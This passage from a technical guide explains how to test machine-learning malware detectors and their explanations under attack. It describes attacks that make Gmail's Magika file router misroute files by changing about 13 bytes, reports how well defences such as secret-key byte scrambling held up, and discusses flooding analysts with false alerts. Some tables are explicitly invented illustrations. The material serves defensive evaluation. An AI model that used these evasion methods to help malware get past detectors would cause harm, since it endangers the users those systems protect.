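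That improvement partly comes from the test's design. The test used files from an earlier attack on the original detector. That attack chose 75 features to change, using a different importance measure. At least 26 of those features were among the 220 removed, so changing them could no longer affect the verdict. A fairer test would compute new explanations for the retrained detector and attack it again.

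### What to show, and to whom

An operator can give different people different explanations. Analysts may need complete attributions, while the developer of a wrongly flagged app may need only enough detail to correct or dispute the verdict. A malware author can pose as that developer, so the tester should assume that attackers can see anything shown to developers.

The operator can compare the options by running the same attack against each. For example, a test could use 500 detected files and allow the attacker 20 submissions per file. An attacker who receives no explanations may still train a substitute model and generate explanations from it.

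| What the submitter sees | Malware that evades | Added by the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 60% | – |
| Verdict and a broad reason, such as "sends text messages" | 61% | 1 point |
| Verdict and the names of the top five features | 68% | 8 points |
| Verdict and signed scores for all features | 85% | 25 points |

With 500 files, a difference of one point could easily be chance, so these results would give no clear reason to withhold the broad explanation. Publishing all the scores would be hard to justify. Whether to publish the five names depends on how much they help honest developers. An operator who publishes them could leave out features that count towards a benign verdict, then repeat the test to see whether the 8-point difference shrinks.

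Explanations meant only for analysts need a different test, because an attacker would have to steal them or get them from someone else. The tester can give the attacker a batch of old reports, with no further access to explanations, and measure how much the reports help against the current detector. If a hundred reports help almost as much as unlimited access, the operator should limit how long it keeps reports and who can export them. Limiting submissions wouldn't stop an attacker from using stolen reports, and even when explanations are public, an attacker can spread requests over many accounts.

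## Testing the whole system and reporting the results

A detector can only flag the files that reach it. In a large service, other programs route each file to a scanner, and people decide what to do about the alerts. An attacker who defeats one of these steps may not need to fool the detector, and testing the detector alone would not reveal the weakness.

### Thirteen bytes and the wrong scanner

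The best-documented example is Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied how it checks attachments. Running the most thorough scanners on every file would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail works in stages. A fast check first compares the file with known malware signatures. If nothing matches, a router identifies the file type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents or one for Windows programs.

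One of Gmail's routers is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file and classifies the file as one of 113 types. Google reported that Magika improved file identification by 12% (measured by F1) over Google's earlier rule-based systems and that 11% more files reached specialised scanners. Its developers never presented it as resistant to attack. They released it as open-source software, and Gmail was using the same weights as the public version, so anyone could attack the production model with white-box access.

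Nasr and colleagues changed only bytes that could vary without breaking the file. Changing at most 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats, including PDF and Word documents. With no limit on the number of changed bytes, it misidentified every file.

The 90% is a misrouting rate. The paper's summary mentions it in the same sentence as sending malware over Gmail, so a reader could easily mistake it for the share of malware that gets through, which nobody measured. Nasr and colleagues once got a malicious PDF through the whole pipeline, between two of their own accounts and with Gmail's permission. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus products already missed. They also had to fool an older file-type tool and remove the .pdf extension, because Gmail appeared to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. Some victims might not open a file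 without an extension.

To turn a misrouting rate into a detection rate, a tester needs to know how well the wrong scanner does. If the attack misroutes a share $m$ of malicious files, the right scanner catches a share $r$ of those it receives, and the wrong scanner catches a share $w$, the system detects

$$D = (1-m)\,r + m\,w$$

Suppose the right scanner catches 95% and the wrong one 10%:

| Files misrouted | Malware the system detects |
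| --- | --- |
| 0% | 95% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 90% | 18.5% |

The PDF scanner has a recall of 95% in every row, so a test of that scanner alone would show no difference.

Misrouting also affects explanations. If a Windows scanner examines a PDF and finds nothing suspicious, its explanation may be faithful but not show that the PDF scanner never ran. Reports should therefore show which file type the router chose and which scanners examined the file.

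### What the defence gained

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a way to protect the router from attackers who have the public model but not the production model, and so must use substitute models in their attacks.

| Defence | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Retrain with a different random seed and keep the weights private | One substitute misrouted 35% of files with 10 changed bytes, and more substitutes raised the rate |
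| Read the bytes from secret positions in the file | Large groups of substitutes still succeeded more than 90% of the time |
| Adversarial training | Attacks succeeded almost every time once they changed more bytes than the training had covered |
| Scramble the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them | An attacker with 512 substitutes misrouted 20% of files with 50 changed bytes |

Adversarial training also lowered the router's accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% when training covered 10 changed bytes and to below 90% when it covered 15. Google put scrambling into production. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method, and adds less than a microsecond per file.

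In the headline comparison, attack success falls from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 bytes. This drop combines the effects of scrambling and of hiding the weights, since only the attacker who succeeded 90% of the time had the weights. Hiding them would not have been enough, because an attacker with many substitute models did almost as well against an ordinary private model as against the public one. Scrambling therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement.

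Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still defeat the defence by obtaining the key or by sending the deployed system enough test files. They wanted to stop the router from being the weakest part of the system, not to make it impossible to fool. They did not measure how much malware passes the whole pipeline with the new router in place.

### Measuring what surrounds the model

**Fallback scanners.** Gmail's rule for files named .pdf worked as a fallback because it sent them to the right scanner whatever file type Magika predicted. For each attacked file, a tester should record which scanners ran and which raised an alarm, then repeat the test with each fallback switched off in turn to see how much it contributes. Fallbacks also add false alarms. If three scanners each wrongly flag a different 0.1% of benign files, sending a million benign files to all three instead of one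 raises the number of false alarms from 1,000 to 3,000.

The fallback can also be a person. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 that attackers had deliberately altered, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring an image. Because the sample included only uncertain cases, it doesn't show how many altered pages the detector confidently classified as legitimate.

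**Alert load.** An attacker can hide an alert among many others without changing its verdict or explanation. Suppose a team can review 400 alerts a day and normally receives 300, of which 150 are real. An attacker then submits harmless files that cause 600 false alarms. If the analysts choose 400 of the 900 alerts at random, they review only about 67 of the 150 real ones. The detector's recall is unchanged, so a tester should count the real alerts that analysts review in time.

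Computing explanations can create a queue too. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that exhaust a system's time or energy as a separate class. LEMNA takes 180 seconds per explanation, so explaining 1,000 unnecessary alerts would take 50 hours of computing.

**Time to recover.** Suppose an attack lets 20 malicious files an hour through. If staff need 6 hours to notice and another 18 to install a repair, 480 files get through. A test team can measure these times in an exercise on a copy of the system, timed from the first attacked file. The exercise should continue until staff have found the files that got through. If explanations were false, staff also have to correct decisions based on them, for example by unblocking a harmless server and blocking the one the malware uses.

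**Analysts' decisions.** To fill the gap left by the practitioner studies, a tester could show simulated alerts to some analysts without an explanation, to some with a correct one and to others with a false one. The test should include false alarms, because otherwise an analyst who calls everything malicious gets a perfect score. The participants should learn afterwards which explanations were false. Here is an invented result for alerts about real malware:

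| Explanation shown | Right decisions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75% |
| Correct | 90% |
| False | 50% |

Analysts do 25 percentage points worse here with false explanations than with none. Comparing false explanations only with correct ones would show a fall of 40 points, but it couldn't separate the harm done by misleading analysts from the loss of useful help. If 30 analysts judge 40 alerts each, the 1,200 decisions come from only 30 people, some more cautious than others, so the error bars should reflect the variation between analysts.

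### Counting joint outcomes

Suppose an attack on 1,000 malicious files leaves 80% of verdicts and 85% of explanations intact. It has changed 200 verdicts and falsified 150 explanations. If all 150 false explanations belong to files whose verdict also changed, 800 files keep both. If the two groups don't overlap, only 650 do. In general, if $a$ and $b$ are the two survival rates, the joint rate $J$ lies between these limits:

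$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ J\ \le\ \min(a,\ b)$$

Multiplying 80% by 85% gives 68%, but that is right only if the two kinds of failure are independent. They may well not be, since changing one feature can affect both the score and the explanation. The tester has to count outcomes file by file, and the two separate rates leave every cell of the count uncertain:

| | Explanation survives | Explanation falsified |
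| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict survives | 650–800 | 0–150 |
| Verdict changes | 50–200 | 0–150 |

The top right cell matters most to analysts, who would see a correct alarm with a false explanation. The bottom left cell matters for a defence that relies on stable explanations.

Each extra stage widens the range. If the router also sends only 90% of the attacked files to the right scanner, the share handled correctly at all three stages could be anywhere from 55% to 80%.

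The same problem arises when a tester runs several attacks. If each of three attacks evades detection with 20% of files, the share of files that the detector catches whichever attack is used could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. A real attacker can try all three on a file, so the report should include this share as well as each attack's success rate.

### How certain is a success rate?

If an attack fails on every file in a test, its true success rate may still be above zero. Suppose the true rate is $p$ and the files are independent. The chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

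$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest tests. A team that wants to claim a success rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 attempts with no successes.

The bound assumes that the files are a random sample of the malware that matters. A thousand slightly different copies of 20 programs may give the tester little more information than 20 files would, and the bound for 20 files is 13.9%. The bound also applies only to the attack that the tester ran, so testing more files can't make up for a weak attack.

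Rates above zero need error bars too. An attack that succeeds on 10 of 50 files has a success rate of 20%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. With 200 successes in 1,000 attempts, the margin is about 2.5 points.

### What to report beside the rate

In the Gmail result, an attacker without the production weights, who trained 512 substitute models and could change 50 bytes, misrouted 20% of files. Reporting those conditions is more useful than saying "the defence is 80% effective", because readers can then judge whether real attackers are likely to have more or less than this attacker did.

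**Attack strength** should be varied and the results plotted as a curve, as in the earlier evasion tests. A single result at a small attack budget would have missed the sudden failure of Nasr and colleagues' adversarially trained router. They warn that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of effort, since a malware author may be able to change a thousand bytes as easily as ten.

The report should also state the attacker's query budget. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a detector that withstands 20 queries per file may still fail after 500.

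**Random seeds** affect detector training, the attack and often the explanation method. The report should give the number of runs and the spread of results, including the worst. It should also state how it counts repeated attacks. If an attack has a 10% chance of success on a file, five independent attempts have a 41% chance of at least one success. Reporting only the 10% would understate the risk from an attacker who can retry, and reporting the 41% without mentioning the five attempts would exaggerate the strength of a single attempt.

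**Adaptive attackers** know about the defence and change their method to defeat it. Nasr and colleagues tested a router that read bytes from secret positions, including against an attacker who sent probe files to work out those positions. This attacker needed less computing power than one who trained substitutes with random positions. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that defeated 13 published defences with attacks designed for each one, and recommend that researchers who propose a defence try to break it themselves. For a system with explanations, the adaptive attacker should know about any monitor that reads them and try to pass its checks.

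### A scorecard for two detectors

The following scorecard compares two invented detectors on the same 1,000 malicious and 99,000 benign files. Each raises 99 false alarms. Detector A is 99.86% accurate and detector B is 99.82% accurate.

The attacker is a malware author who knows each detector's features and explanation method but not its weights. The attacker can add ten features and submit each file 20 times, and tries to evade detection or, failing that, to falsify the explanation. An explanation counts as correct if it passes a deletion test and its top five reasons include evidence that the testers recorded beforehand, such as the address of the Trojan's server.

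| Per 1,000 malicious files | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, no attack | 960 | 920 |
| Flagged with a correct explanation, no attack | 900 | 870 |
| Flagged under attack | 820 | 750 |
| Flagged with a correct explanation under attack | 420 | 700 |
| Flagged with a false explanation under attack | 400 | 50 |
| Flagged with a correct explanation under attack, range over five training runs | 380–450 | 660–720 |

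Detector A is better on the first three rows. It catches more malware with and without an attack, and it explains more of the malware correctly when there is no attack. A buyer who tested detection under attack but checked explanations only on unaltered files would choose A.

For a team that relies on explanations, the choice of detector depends on what analysts do with them. With the invented results above, analysts make the right decision on 90% of real alerts with a correct explanation and 50% of those with a false one. Under attack, detector A leads to 420 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.5 = 578 right decisions and detector B to 700 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.5 = 655. B therefore leads to 77 more right decisions than A, although it flags 70 fewer malicious files.

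The team could also buy A and hide its explanations. Analysts would then be right on 75% of 820 alerts, or 615. That is better than showing explanations that are often false, but worse than B.

The team's choice depends on how well analysts handle false explanations and how often attacks occur. If analysts were right on more than 72% of alerts with false explanations, A would lead to more right decisions even under attack. Without an attack, the same calculation gives 840 right decisions for A and 808 for B, so B is the better choice only if more than about 29% of the malware the team receives comes from attackers like the one in the test. A team that mostly sees mass-produced malware might choose A, while one that expects targeted attacks should choose B.

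An email service that automatically deletes every flagged attachment should also choose A. Nobody reads the explanations before the deletion, so the relevant figures are 820 and 750.

A single combined score would hide these differences, because whoever calculated it would have to choose weights with a particular buyer in mind. A supplier should publish the counts and let buyers apply their own weights.

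### What official texts require

Neither the US government's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning nor the EU's main legal provision on the security of AI systems requires anyone to test explanations under attack.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary. It classifies attacks and discusses defences but doesn't set a test that products must pass. Its index of attack classes includes evasion, several kinds of poisoning and attacks on privacy, but no attacks on explanations. It defines an integrity violation in terms of predictions that suit the attacker. A prediction-preserving attack doesn't fit that definition well, because the prediction stays correct.

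The taxonomy supports parts of a fuller evaluation. Vassilev and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks and point out that robustness can trade off against both accuracy and explainability. They recommend measuring such properties together and plotting them against each other. If one axis showed how much malware a detector catches under attack and the other showed how many of its alerts have correct explanations under attack, neither detector in the scorecard would be better on both.

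*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. Where appropriate, they must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

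Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance". It doesn't mention explanations, but an explanation is arguably an output, so a regulator could read the requirement as covering them. The text doesn't settle the question or prescribe a test. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, and a malware detector doesn't become one simply by using machine learning.

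The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

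| Reason for high-risk status | Article 15 applies from |
| --- | --- |
| One of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| A connection with products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

For most systems already on the market by then, the rules will apply only if their design later changes significantly. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 15, but it added a reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of that law will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

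Laboratories that compare antivirus products can follow guidance from industry groups such as the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. A good laboratory result is evidence about a product's explanations only if the laboratory tested them, so a buyer should ask to see the test plan.

A buyer who needs reliable explanations can require them in the contract. For detector B, it might specify that at least 65% of attacked malicious files be flagged with a correct explanation, against the attacker described in the scorecard. It should also require the supplier to repeat the test after every change to the model, the router or the explanation method.
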